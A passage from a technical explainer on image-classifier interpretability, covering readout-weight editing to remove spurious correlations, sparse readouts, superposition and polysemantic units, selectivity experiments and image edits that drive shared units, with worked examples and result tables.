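|---|---|
| Long diagonal lines | fireboat, fountain, suspension bridge, steel arch bridge |
| Animal faces | Shih-Tzu, Maltese dog, orangutan, three-toed sloth |
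| Round holes | manhole cover, microphone, saltshaker, thimble |

Because the classes come from the readout weights, this method could reveal features that a handful of top photographs would miss. For example, Ju and colleagues found no spiders among the top photographs for another unit, although spiders were among its features. But they chose the 12 pictures for unit 0 to match the features in its top photographs, so the neat division into three groups partly reflects that choice.

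The grouping also doesn't show which classes the unit leads the classifier to confuse. If its weights to fireboat and suspension bridge are about equal, it hardly affects the margin between them. It would cause more confusion on an image from a class with a low weight, such as a crane with long diagonal beams, by raising the scores of all four classes in the first group relative to the correct one.

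Averaged over all units in the layer, the pictures produced activations between 31 and 36, compared with 25 for the three photographs with the strongest activations. Eight computer vision practitioners found the pictures easiest to understand 80% of the time, compared with 4% for ordinary feature visualizations. Among 20 other people, the figures were 43% and 17%, and a version without CLIP did almost as well, at 40%.

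These ratings measure how clear a picture looks, not whether people understood the unit correctly. Part of the clarity comes from asking for a recognisable class, and raising $\gamma$ makes the class clearer while lowering the unit's activation somewhat. (CLIP can also misread the class name. For "cornet, horn, trumpet, trump", it may add the face of Donald Trump.)

### Editing the readout weights

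Once a person has chosen the units behind a false correlation, Ju and colleagues adjust the readout weights so that those units matter less to one class. They advise against deleting the units because every class has a readout weight from every unit. Deleting the invented jet unit, for example, would help the model classify some fountain images, but it would also remove 2.2 points from fireboat's margin over bridge.

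To measure how much it matters, they compare the probability of class $i$ with and without unit $k$. Let $s'_j$ be the score of class $j$ without the unit and $p'_j$ the corresponding probability. Putting the unit back adds $a_k w_{jk}$ to each score, and dividing the two softmax formulas gives

$$\frac{p_i}{p'_i} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s'_j}}{\sum_j e^{s'_j}\,e^{a_k(w_{jk} - w_{ik})}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p'_j\,e^{a_k(w_{jk} - w_{ik})}}$$

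The unit's weights appear only as differences between classes, as in the margin formula. On the invented fountain picture, the jet unit lowers the probability of "fountain" from 55% to 44% (a ratio of 0.80) and raises the probability of "fireboat" from 37% to 54% (a ratio of 1.46).

They then retrain the readout weights on the original training images with an extra penalty on the distance between this ratio and a target. A target of 1 means the unit should leave the probability of the class unchanged. In some experiments they use a target slightly above 1, which preserves part of the unit's effect.

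Pushes in opposite directions can cancel, so a ratio of 1 isn't quite equivalent to removing the differences between the weights, although Ju and colleagues treat it that way. In the invented example, raising the jet unit's weight to fountain from 0.6 to about 0.82 gives a ratio of 1. The unit still lowers fountain's margin over fireboat by 0.16, but it raises fountain's margin over bridge enough to compensate.

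This edit corrects the fountain picture, where fountain now scores 4.64 to fireboat's 4.4, but the fireboat picture is now misclassified as fountain, 5.04 to 4.8. Editing does less damage than deletion because it preserves the margin between fireboat and bridge, but the conflict between fountain and fireboat remains. Retraining has to change other weights too to resolve it.

### How much the edits helped

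Ju and colleagues first tested their edit on small ResNet-18 classifiers for five kinds of animal, with a false correlation planted in each. In one, every training picture of a dog also contained a chair. They tested each classifier on pictures of the same animal without the planted feature and compared their edit with a simpler penalty on the unit's contribution to the one class. The last two columns show how often a separate concept-based method ranked the planted feature among the three leading explanations for a mistake.

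| Class and planted feature | Accuracy before | Simpler penalty | Edit | Planted feature in top three, before | After edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, chair | 49.35% | −2.74 | +12.37 | 81.7% | 3.7% |
| Cat, book | 67.61% | −4.09 | +2.65 | 93.5% | 40.5% |
| Bird, sand | 58.51% | −6.53 | +19.27 | 94.4% | 89.3% |
| Dog, water | 39.22% | +4.65 | +3.22 | 85.0% | 41.7% |
| Cat, keyboard | 54.53% | +7.66 | +23.29 | 38.3% | 8.0% |

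The edit raised accuracy in all five cases and beat the simpler penalty in four. In the bird case, accuracy rose by 19 points, but sand remained a leading explanation for almost nine in ten mistakes, so most of that gain may have little to do with sand.

Similarly, a chair unit barely fires on a dog picture without a chair, so lowering its weight can't do much for that picture. The improvement must come mainly from the other weights and the biases, which also change during retraining. Ju and colleagues don't report the effect of the same amount of extra training without the penalty, which is the comparison the experiment most needs. The accuracy figures, like the class gains after ablation, also leave out false positives.

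Waterbirds is a harder test because mistakes in both directions count. Its two classes are waterbirds and landbirds, and during training 95% of the birds in each class appear against the matching background, water or land. The usual measure is accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Ju and colleagues inspected 30 of the 2,048 units in a ResNet-50 and edited six that responded to water or forest.

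| Method | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.73% | 66.04% |
| Edit | 91.35% | 68.38% |
| Edit, with selected checkpoint | 90.65% | 72.43% |
| JTT | 86.76% | 71.50% |
| DISC | 89.78% | 83.64% |

The edit alone gained only about two points. The larger gain came from choosing the saved version of the network with the best accuracy on its weaker class, and the table doesn't include an ordinary network chosen the same way. JTT trains a second time, giving more weight to images the network first got wrong. DISC, which does by far the best on the worst group, uses an extra dataset of concepts and blends training images together. Editing six units is easier to inspect and lowers average accuracy less than DISC does, but it removes much less of the bias.

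The last tests had no planted feature. Ju and colleagues used ResNet-50 networks trained on Flowers102 and Food101, which are collections of flower and food photographs. In each network, they edited three units for the class with the lowest accuracy. One of the units edited in the flower network responded to watermarks in the photographs of sweet peas.

| Method | Flowers102, worst class | Flowers102, average | Food101, worst class | Food101, average |
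|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.33% | 84.66% | 43.2% | 82.65% |
| Class weighting | 33.33% | 84.72% | 53.6% | 82.99% |
| Focal loss | 33.33% | 84.76% | 39.6% | 82.69% |
| Edit | 58.33% | 84.26% | 58.0% | 82.20% |

The flower class may have very few test images. The two accuracies equal 4/12 and 7/12, so the number of images must be a multiple of 12. *Automated flower classification over a large number of classes*, by Nilsback and Zisserman, defines the standard split, which has at least 20 test images per class. Under that split, this class has at least 24 test images, and at least six more are classified correctly.

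Ju and colleagues don't state which split they used, but their results suggest a large test set. The lowest accuracy after the edit was 49.58%, in another class, which is only possible with at least 119 test images. No class in the dataset has more than 258 images, according to TensorFlow's description, so a large share of that class must have been in the test set. If the class that was worst before the edit had 24 test images, $z$ in the paired test would be at most 2.4, which is weak evidence because the researchers had selected the class and the three units.

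Food101 has 250 test images per class, so the edit's gain of 37 images there is more reliable. But class weighting, which gives the weak class more influence in training, gained 26 images without anyone inspecting a unit, and it also raised average accuracy. The edit lowered the average by 0.45 points, or about 114 of the 25,250 test images, so the other classes must have lost about 150 correct answers, roughly four for every one the weak class gained.

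These gains may also be somewhat too high. Ju and colleagues say in one passage that the misclassified images they used to find units came from the test set, and in another that they came from the validation set. If they used test images, they chose the units partly to fit the same images on which they later measured the gain.

### Starting from what the units actually did

A simpler way to trace a mistake is to ask which active unit did most to favour the wrong class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, computed this for each misclassified image as

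$$\gamma_k = a_k\,(w_{pk} - w_{yk})$$

where $p$ is the predicted class and $y$ is the correct one. This is the unit's term in the margin formula with the sign reversed. On the invented fountain picture, the jet unit scores +0.6 and the basin unit −0.9, so this method finds the jet unit where NeuroInspect's loss prefers the basin. Wong and colleagues then set the top unit to zero and checked whether the network gave the correct label.

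They did this in networks with sparse readout layers. A sparse readout uses the same units as before, but training penalises its weights until most are zero, so each class depends on far fewer units. In a ResNet-50, cutting the number of units per class from 2,048 to 20 or 30 reduced accuracy only slightly. Using only the ten units with the largest weights for each class gave 69.78% accuracy, compared with 72.24% using all the nonzero weights. With the original readout, the top ten gave only 58.46%, compared with 74.03% using all the weights.

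Sparsity also made the classifier easier to predict. Wong and colleagues showed people pictures of five units for an unnamed class and asked which of three images the network would score highest for it. People were right 63% of the time with the sparse readout and 36% of the time with the original one. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

In an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with a sparse readout, setting one unit to zero corrected 26% of the mistakes, or 5,673 images. This share is probably higher than it would be with the original readout, which spreads each decision over many more units. It also doesn't count the correct answers that depend on the same units, so it doesn't show that switching those units off permanently would improve the network.

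The units were usually responding to something visible in the image. People who saw these images without labels said the feature favouring the wrong class was present in 71% of cases, compared with 17% for a random feature. In 60% of cases, they thought the wrong class's feature matched the image better than the leading feature of the correct class. Many of these mistakes therefore happened because a unit correctly detected something that counted towards the wrong class. In one case, red tips led the network to mistake another object for maracas.

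The network was more likely to confuse pairs of classes that shared more units in the sparse readout. For example, pier and suspension bridge share several units, and the network confused them in 16% of images in one direction and 24% in the other. This correlation doesn't show that sharing units caused the confusion, because piers and bridges look alike, and that resemblance would probably lead to both shared units and mistakes.

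There has been little recent work on repairing class confusion unit by unit. The clearest example is from 2025. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, compare a unit's typical activation on the misclassified and correctly classified images of the same class:

$$\delta_k^y = \text{median}(a_k \mid y,\ \text{wrong}) - \text{median}(a_k \mid y,\ \text{right})$$

If $\delta_k^y$ is above zero, the method treats the unit as biased, sets it to zero and retrains the readout weights. For example, if misclassified fountains tend to have jets and correctly classified ones don't, the method flags the jet unit for the fountain class. Unlike NeuroInspect, it doesn't need a person to choose the units, and it compares misclassified images with correctly classified ones.

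Zheng and colleagues' method can miss the features that NeuroInspect calls insufficient. Suppose again that the network learned to associate dogs with chairs. The chair unit fires less on the dogs that the network misclassifies, so $\delta$ is negative for dog, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that the unit is relevant to the class. The method can still identify the unit through another class, but only if the data include images such as cats on chairs that the network mistakes for dogs.

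Zheng and colleagues prove that the repair brings a simplified linear model closer to an unbiased one if each unit responds about equally to the core and the spurious feature. In that model, the benefit comes from a better weight on the core feature, while the weight on the spurious feature doesn't change. They also expect the repair to lower average accuracy slightly while improving results on the worst group, much as in the Waterbirds table.

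### When many changes fix the same mistake

A change that fixes an error may not reveal its cause. In the last hidden layer, almost any unit with different weights to the two classes could reverse the result if its activation changed enough. The repair a method reports depends on the penalty.

Let $m$ be the correct class's deficit and $d_k$ the unit's weight to the correct class minus its weight to the rival. If the method minimises $|\omega|_1$ alone, it puts the whole change on the unit with the largest $|d_k|$. If it minimises $|\omega|_2$ alone, it spreads the change over all the units:

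$$\omega_k = \frac{m\,d_k}{\sum_j d_j^2}$$

In the invented fountain example, with only the two units free to change, the first penalty raises the basin unit by 0.22 and leaves the jet unit unchanged. The second raises the basin unit by 0.20 and lowers the jet unit by 0.07. Both changes only tie the scores, so fountain needs very slightly more to win. The picture and the network are the same in both explanations, and only the penalty differs.

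Some repairs make no sense for the image and can be ruled out. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2021) changes concepts, such as snow or stripes, where NeuroInspect changes units. Its loss inspired the one in NeuroInspect and has the same penalties. Each concept is represented by a direction in the last hidden layer that separates images with the concept from images without it. The method can't add a concept that the image already contains, remove one that is absent, or add more of a concept than was seen in other images.

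They showed why these limits matter with a network that had learned to recognize dogs from pictures with either water or a bed. When the network missed a dog that was already in water, a version of the method without the limits suggested adding water. More water would have corrected the label, but a lack of water can't explain why the network missed the dog. With the limits, the score for water dropped.

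The best way to check an explanation method is to test it on a network whose flaw is known in advance. Abid and colleagues trained 20 small classifiers with planted correlations, then used their method to find the three concepts that best explained each mistake. The planted concept was among the three 95% of the time, compared with 4% for control networks trained without the correlation, so the method wasn't just picking out whatever was missing from the picture. In another test, they gradually turned a photograph of a green apple grey. As the probability of "Granny Smith" fell, the score for greenness as the explanation rose.

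This is good evidence that a counterfactual ranking can recover a real cause, at least when the correlation is strong and the cause is one of the concepts on the list. But it concerns directions that combine many units. Wong and colleagues tested single units more directly by setting them to zero, which can show that a mistake would not have happened without a unit's activation. Even then, the unit need not be the only cause. If the correct class lost by a small enough margin, setting either of two units to zero could correct the same mistake. In their network, setting the top unit to zero left about three quarters of the mistakes uncorrected.

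Ju and colleagues also had networks with known flaws, so they could have checked whether the units that respond most to chairs ranked near the top for images of dogs without chairs. Instead, they report the results of editing units that a person picked from the ranking, and those results depend on the person's choices and the retraining as much as on the ranking.

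## Why networks share units between classes

In the invented example, deleting the water jet unit and editing its weight both improved recognition of the fountain but worsened recognition of the fireboat, because the two classes depend on the same unit. There are three main explanations for why training produces units like this. Several classes may share a visible feature, so that one detector can work for all of them (reuse). The network may represent more features than it has units (superposition). Or unrelated features may end up on the same unit by accident, even when there are enough units to keep them separate (incidental polysemanticity). All three explanations could apply to one network.

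### Reuse

A wheel detector helps a network recognise buses, bicycles and tow trucks. If each class needed its own, the network would use many units on near-copies, and each copy would learn from only one class's pictures. *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (Liang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method meant to make filters serve fewer classes, but sharing is so common that the method still allows for it.

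Sharing units can let a network distinguish the same classes with far fewer units. Ten units that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, so they could in principle distinguish 1,000 classes if each class had its own combination. But almost every combination would then belong to some class, so a single wrong activation would usually change the answer. Real networks have far more units, and the extra ones can help identify the correct class when an activation is wrong.

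Reuse need not cause any conflict, because a wheel unit with equal readout weights to bus and bicycle leaves the margin between them unchanged.

But training often has a good reason to make the weights unequal. Suppose a network has to tell fireboats from fountains using only the jet unit, and the training set has 100 pictures of each class:

| Training pictures | Fireboats | Fountains | Best probability of "fireboat" |
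|---|---|---|---|
| With a jet | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Without a jet | 10 | 40 | 20% |

The usual training loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match these frequencies. The fireboat logit minus the fountain logit must then be ln(60/40) = 0.41 with a jet and ln(20/80) = −1.39 without one. If the unit's activation is 2 whenever a jet is present, its weight to fireboat must be 0.90 higher than its weight to fountain.

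The network then labels every picture that contains a jet as "fireboat". With this unit, it gets 130 of the 200 pictures right, compared with about 100 by guessing, but it mislabels 60 fountains, which is most of them. Training has worked as intended, because a jet is better evidence for a fireboat than for a fountain in this dataset. Other units can prevent these mistakes if together they favour fountain by more than 0.41.

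### Superposition

Reuse can't easily explain why a unit responds to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites an earlier image model in which one unit responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Superposition is the best-known explanation for such units.

The idea depends on treating a feature as a direction, which is the pattern the feature adds to a layer's list of activations. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. A layer with $m$ units can hold only $m$ directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, the network also gets a weak false reading of every feature whose direction partly points the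 same way.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They used a small network that compresses a list of feature strengths $x$ into fewer numbers $h$ and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $b$ is a list of biases. In the artificial data, each feature was absent with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimised the squared error, with more weight on the more important features.

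With five features and two hidden dimensions, the number of features the network kept and their arrangement depended on sparsity, which is how often the features were absent. When features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a regular pentagon.

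Call the five features A to E, in order around the circle. Neighbours are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, while features two steps apart overlap by cos 144° = −0.81. Here are the network's readings for four cases, in which every feature present has strength 1:

| Feature | Only A present | Only A present, bias −0.31 | B and E present | B and E present, bias −0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
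| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |

When only A is present, its neighbours B and E each get a false reading of 0.31. A negative bias removes both false readings but also weakens the reading of A.

When B and E are present and A is absent, they each add 0.31 to A's reading, for a total of 0.62. The readings for B and E are only 0.19 each, because their directions partly cancel. The bias makes this worse by lowering A's reading to 0.31 and the other two to zero. No better way of reading the two hidden numbers could fix this, because B and E together produce exactly the same numbers as A alone at strength 0.62.

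Suppose an image classifier represents jets of water with some of the same units it uses for dogs' faces and diagonal lines. A picture of a dog on a bridge, which contains both a dog's face and diagonal lines, would then send the next layer a moderate signal for a jet of water. This would somewhat raise the classifier's score for "fireboat".

Sparsity makes this kind of mistake rare enough for sharing units to be worth the risk. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the five appear together in 8% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is absent half the time.

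Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the cost of interference. For inputs with one feature at full strength, the error is

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\text{ReLU}(\|W_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. The first sum is the cost of reading a feature that is present too weakly, or not at all. The second is the cost of false readings. ReLU removes negative readings, so opposite directions cause no error while only one feature is present.

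With equal importance and no bias, the five-feature example gives these errors:

| Arrangement | Features kept | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 2 | 3 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.95 |

The pentagon is only slightly better than the opposite pairs here, but a bias of about −0.2 reduces its error to 0.32. (The best biases would also help the opposite pairs, but only to 0.8.)

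*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats the same trade-off as dividing dimensions among features. A feature's capacity is the fraction of a dimension it effectively has to itself, and the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Each of the five features in the pentagon has a capacity of 0.4, for a total of 2. A feature may get a full dimension, share one or get none, depending on its importance.

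These toy models show that superposition can happen, but they don't show how common it is in image classifiers. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks. The hidden values in their model can also be negative, while the activations in a ResNet's last hidden layer can't. That layer could contain this exact pentagon only if its units had a positive baseline activation.

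### A thousand class scores from 512 units

ResNet-18 computes its 1,000 ImageNet class scores from only 512 activations. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, use this to illustrate how common superposition is. They treat each class's list of readout weights as its direction.

Classes have to share units in this layer because it has fewer than 1,000 units for 1,000 classes. For the same reason, the class directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

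They don't prove that the overlap is large. For $d$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, a result called the Welch bound says that the largest overlap, ignoring its sign, must be at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{d-m}{m(d-1)}}$$

With 1,000 directions in 512 dimensions, this is about 0.03, a tenth of the overlap between neighbours in the pentagon. Similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, probably overlap much more. The likely reason is that they share visible features, since 512 dimensions leave enough room for them to overlap less.

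A classifier also has an easier task than the toy model, because it only has to give the correct class the highest score, not recover the strength of every feature. Even in two dimensions, 1,000 class directions could be spaced evenly around a circle, and each class would score highest when the activations pointed in its direction. The margins would be so small that almost any noise would change the answer, but 512 dimensions leave far more room between directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with up to 90 classes and 30 hidden dimensions, and accuracy stayed above 95%.

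The count also doesn't show that a unit mixes unrelated features, because the number of classes isn't the number of visual features. A network might represent 1,000 classes with a few hundred shared features, such as wheels and fur, or it might use many thousands. The features would outnumber the units only in the second case.

Adding units doesn't stop classes from sharing them either. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Singla and colleagues studied had enough units for each class to have two of its own, but its classes still shared many of them.

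Recent experiments on image models have mostly studied superposition through deliberate attacks rather than ordinary mistakes. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four image datasets, with a narrow layer before the class scores. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, this layer had between 20 and 100 dimensions. In transformers without the narrow layer, a standard penalty on large weights caused the network to use fewer dimensions than it had, so a layer's width isn't always a good guide to how many dimensions the network uses.

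In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They acknowledge that nobody can measure superposition directly in a real model, so they used a sparse autoencoder's error as a substitute.

The narrow-layer networks would be well suited to studying confusion, because researchers could narrow the layer step by step and record which pairs of classes the network starts to mix up. New mistakes mostly between unrelated classes would point to interference, while lost detail would be a simpler explanation for mistakes between similar classes.

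### Unrelated features on one unit by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* offers a different explanation for polysemantic units, which applies even when a network has enough units for every feature. Before training, a network's weights are random, so each unit responds slightly more to some features than to others. Training strengthens these small differences. If the same unit initially responds more strongly than any other to both dog faces and car bodies, it may end up representing both.

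Simple arithmetic gives an idea of how often this could happen. Suppose a layer has $m$ units and each of $n$ features settles on the unit that matched it best at the start. Any two features choose the same unit with probability $1/m$, so the expected number of pairs that share a unit is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

If each of 256 features were assigned at random to one of 1,024 units, about 32 pairs of features would be expected to share a unit, even though at least three quarters of the units would have no feature.

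Two conditions help accidental sharing of a unit between features survive training. First, something has to concentrate each feature on a single unit, such as a penalty on total activation. Second, sharing has to cause little error. In the simplest model, a unit can be positive for one feature and negative for another, so two features that never appear together don't interfere, and training wouldn't reduce any error by separating them. If they often appeared together, the resulting errors would lead training to separate them.

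*What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows through theory and experiments that both penalties and random noise in the units can produce this result. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study also observed the mechanism in trained models, although the theory covers only simplified ones. It remains unclear how many polysemantic units in a large image classifier arose this way.

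A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are at right angles in a layer with two units. If the directions are rotated by 45°, each unit responds to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, so the network can still read both features without interference. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses the same distinction.

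Something similar can happen in layers without negative activations. Suppose a jet raises units 1 and 2 equally, while a dog's face raises only unit 1. Unit 1 is polysemantic, but the next layer can detect the jet from unit 2 and the dog's face from unit 1 minus unit 2, without false detections.

These explanations make different predictions. If a shortage of units is the only cause, mixing should become unnecessary once the layer has room for every feature. If accidents are the cause, doubling the number of units should only halve the number of shared pairs. Accidental pairs should change when researchers retrain the network from a different random start, whereas wheels should remain useful for recognizing both buses and bicycles every time.

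Retraining wouldn't easily separate reuse from superposition. Stevinson and colleagues found that models trained on similar data develop similar patterns of interference, so some pairs of unrelated classes may also share units again after retraining.

In the ResNet-18 unit that serves both bridges and dogs, reuse can explain the diagonal lines, but the animal faces may come from superposition or chance.

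### Training networks to be more or less selective

If sharing is useful, forcing units to specialise should make a network worse. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested this by changing how selective units became during training. They argue that ablation can't answer the question, because it removes a unit from a network that was trained with it.

They added the class selectivity index to the training loss:

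$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here $\mu_{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the units in each convolutional layer, averaged over the layers. A positive $\alpha$ rewards selective units, a negative $\alpha$ penalises them, and zero gives ordinary training. Each version of a network was trained 20 times from different random starts.

Lower selectivity did surprisingly little harm:

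| Network and images | Reduction in average selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | from 51.57% to 53.60% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no detectable change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 2.5 | no detectable change |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of about 20 | down by about 2% |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 5 | down by 0.5% |
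| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | by a factor of 10 | down by about 1% |

Raising selectivity was much more damaging than lowering it. In ResNet-18, even the smallest increase Leavitt and Morcos tried lowered accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25%. The other two networks also got worse. They checked whether the units had stopped firing on most images, but this didn't explain the drop in accuracy.

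A unit with an index of 0.35 fires about 2.1 times as strongly for its preferred class as for the average of the others. At 0.22 the ratio is about 1.6, and at 0.12 it is about 1.3. So even after ordinary training, the typical unit was far from a detector for one class.

The two-point gain on Tiny ImageNet is harder to interpret because an extra constraint during training can improve accuracy just by reducing overfitting, and CIFAR-10 showed no such gain. The more reliable finding is that networks can tolerate much lower selectivity than they normally learn. In a summary, Meta AI (2020) also reported that less selective networks were more robust to blur and noise but more vulnerable to targeted attacks.

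A unit's selectivity can also fall without any loss of information. Suppose a unit's average activation is 2.0 for fireboats and 0.2 for every other class, which gives a selectivity index of 0.82. If training adds 2 to its activation on every image, the averages become 4.0 and 2.2 and the index falls to 0.29. The biases of the class scores can cancel the added constant, so every margin between classes stays the same.

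In the first of two checks, Leavitt and Morcos compared whole layers using a method that ignores rotations, rescaling and constant shifts. The low-selectivity networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other, so the penalty must have done more than add a constant or spread the same information over different units.

The second check was a search for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Lowering the selectivity of single units generally lowered this maximum too, but in the last two convolutional layers the maximum stayed about the same. So near the output, the networks could still separate classes through combinations of units when single units were less selective. This makes sense because the class scores are weighted combinations of units.

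### Low selectivity is not the same as polysemanticity

A unit's selectivity doesn't depend on whether the features that activate it are related, so these results don't show that unrelated mixtures are good for a network. The table shows four invented units in a network with 200 classes, the number in Tiny ImageNet. Each unit's activation averages 2.0 for the classes it responds to and 0.2 for the rest.

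| What activates the unit | Classes it responds to | Selectivity | Polysemantic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight horizontal edges | 100 | 0.29 | No |
| Jets of water | Fireboat and fountain | 0.81 | No |
| Dog faces and car bodies | One dog breed and one car | 0.81 | Yes |
| Jets of water and flags | Fireboat only | 0.82 | Yes |

The edge unit has the lowest selectivity, but it responds to one coherent feature. The jet unit and the dog-and-car unit have the same selectivity index, although only the dog-and-car unit mixes unrelated features. The last unit responds to a single class and is still polysemantic, because it responds to both jets and flags.

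Leavitt and Morcos's penalty could lower selectivity by making units respond to more general features, by making them mix unrelated features, or by reducing the differences between class averages. Their accuracy figures can't show which of these happened. To find out, one would have to compare what activates the units with and without the penalty, for example by using Mu and Andreas's formulas.

The experiments with higher selectivity have a similar limit. They suggest that a network performs worse when its units may serve only a few classes, which fits the reuse explanation well. An edge detector in an early layer, for example, would be much less useful if it responded to only one class. But Leavitt and Morcos got similar results when they applied the penalty to only the first three or the last three layers, so the drop in performance doesn't come from the early layers alone.

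### Training filters for particular classes

Liang and colleagues found a gentler way to make filters specialise. They worked only on the last convolutional layer, where they gave each filter a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, for every class. Each filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class. In some rounds of training, the method multiplies each filter's activation by its gate for the image's correct class, which blocks filters that belong to other classes. The other rounds train the network normally, and the finished network doesn't use gates.

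Together, the two kinds of training minimise

$$L = \text{CE}(y,\hat y) + \lambda_1\,\text{CE}(y,\hat y^{G}) + \lambda_2\,d(\|G\|_1,g)$$

where $y$ is the correct class, $\hat y$ is the network's ordinary answer and $\hat y^{G}$ is its answer with the gates $G$ applied. CE stands for cross-entropy. The last term penalises the sum of all the gates when it exceeds a limit $g$, so it discourages filters from serving many classes. Several classes can still share a filter if this helps enough.

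| Network and images | Filters | Classes | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, class-specific training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 10 | 91.69% | 91.92% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 512 | 1,000 | 69.76% | 67.84% |

On CIFAR-10, the difference is only 23 of the 10,000 test images, too small to count as an improvement. On ImageNet, the share of misclassified images rose from 30.24% to 32.16%. One plausible reason is that the ImageNet network has too few filters to give up much sharing. It has about one for every two classes, while the CIFAR-10 network has about six for each class. The two networks and datasets also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish that the number of filters is the cause.

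The CIFAR-10 result seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos, who found that higher selectivity sharply reduced accuracy in the same type of network on the same images. But Leavitt and Morcos directly rewarded large differences between a unit's average activations for different classes, usually in every convolutional layer, while Liang and colleagues required the network to classify an image correctly when only the filters for its class were open.

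That second requirement constrains the filters less than it seems to, because the gates reveal the correct class. If every filter fired equally on every image, none would be detecting anything, but the network could still identify the class from which gates were open. The ordinary rounds of training rule out this extreme case, but a filter could still respond to several classes to some extent.

Liang and colleagues measured how much a filter's activation reveals about the class it is most closely tied to. The average score rose from 0.11 to 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.55 to 0.63 on ImageNet. The filters became more specialised, but the changes were moderate and may be small enough to avoid the losses that Leavitt and Morcos saw.

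Liang and colleagues also switched off the filters most closely related to one class, then to two, and compared confusion matrices for the ordinary and class-specific networks. This tests how cleanly the filters divide between classes, not whether the intact class-specific network makes fewer mistakes between unrelated classes, such as dogs and bridges. Overall accuracy alone can't settle this either, because a network could make fewer of those mistakes and still lose accuracy if it became worse at telling similar classes apart.

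## Changing the image to drive a shared unit

Removing a unit or editing its weights changes the network, which may itself disturb the class scores. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the picture instead. If a unit links an unrelated feature to a class, adding that feature to a picture should move the prediction towards the class.

In the invented example, the jet unit doesn't fire on a picture of a fountain without a jet, and fountain leads fireboat by 3.0 to 2.6. Pasting in a jet that raises the unit's activation to 2 makes fireboat win by 4.4 to 4.2, as before. A smaller jet that raises the activation only to 1 leaves fountain ahead by 3.6 to 3.5. An edit can therefore change the unit's activation as expected without changing the label.

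### Pasting objects into photographs

In 2020, Mu and Andreas tried this on the ResNet-18 trained on Places, whose units they had already described with logical formulas. For a given scene class, they listed the units with the highest readout weights and looked for formulas containing a concept that didn't fit the class. They then edited a photograph by hand to activate or silence one of those units.

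One unit that contributes to "clean room" (a dust-free room for laboratory work or manufacturing) also detects ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Another edit removed a feature instead of adding one. A unit that contributes to "swimming hole" fires for water that isn't blue, and making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto".

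Adding a cradle to an image of a street also changed the classifier's label to "fire escape", and adding laundry machines to a forest path changed it to "viaduct". The cradle probably worked through the unit that detects vertical rails. If so, the two classes share a feature, since cradles and fire escapes both have bars.

Mu and Andreas then tested the edited pictures on three other networks trained on Places: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. Blue water led many of the models to predict "grotto", but the igloo led only the ResNet-18 they had probed to predict "clean room". They infer that the link between water colour and scene comes from a bias in the training photographs, while the link between igloos and clean rooms arose by chance in that one network.

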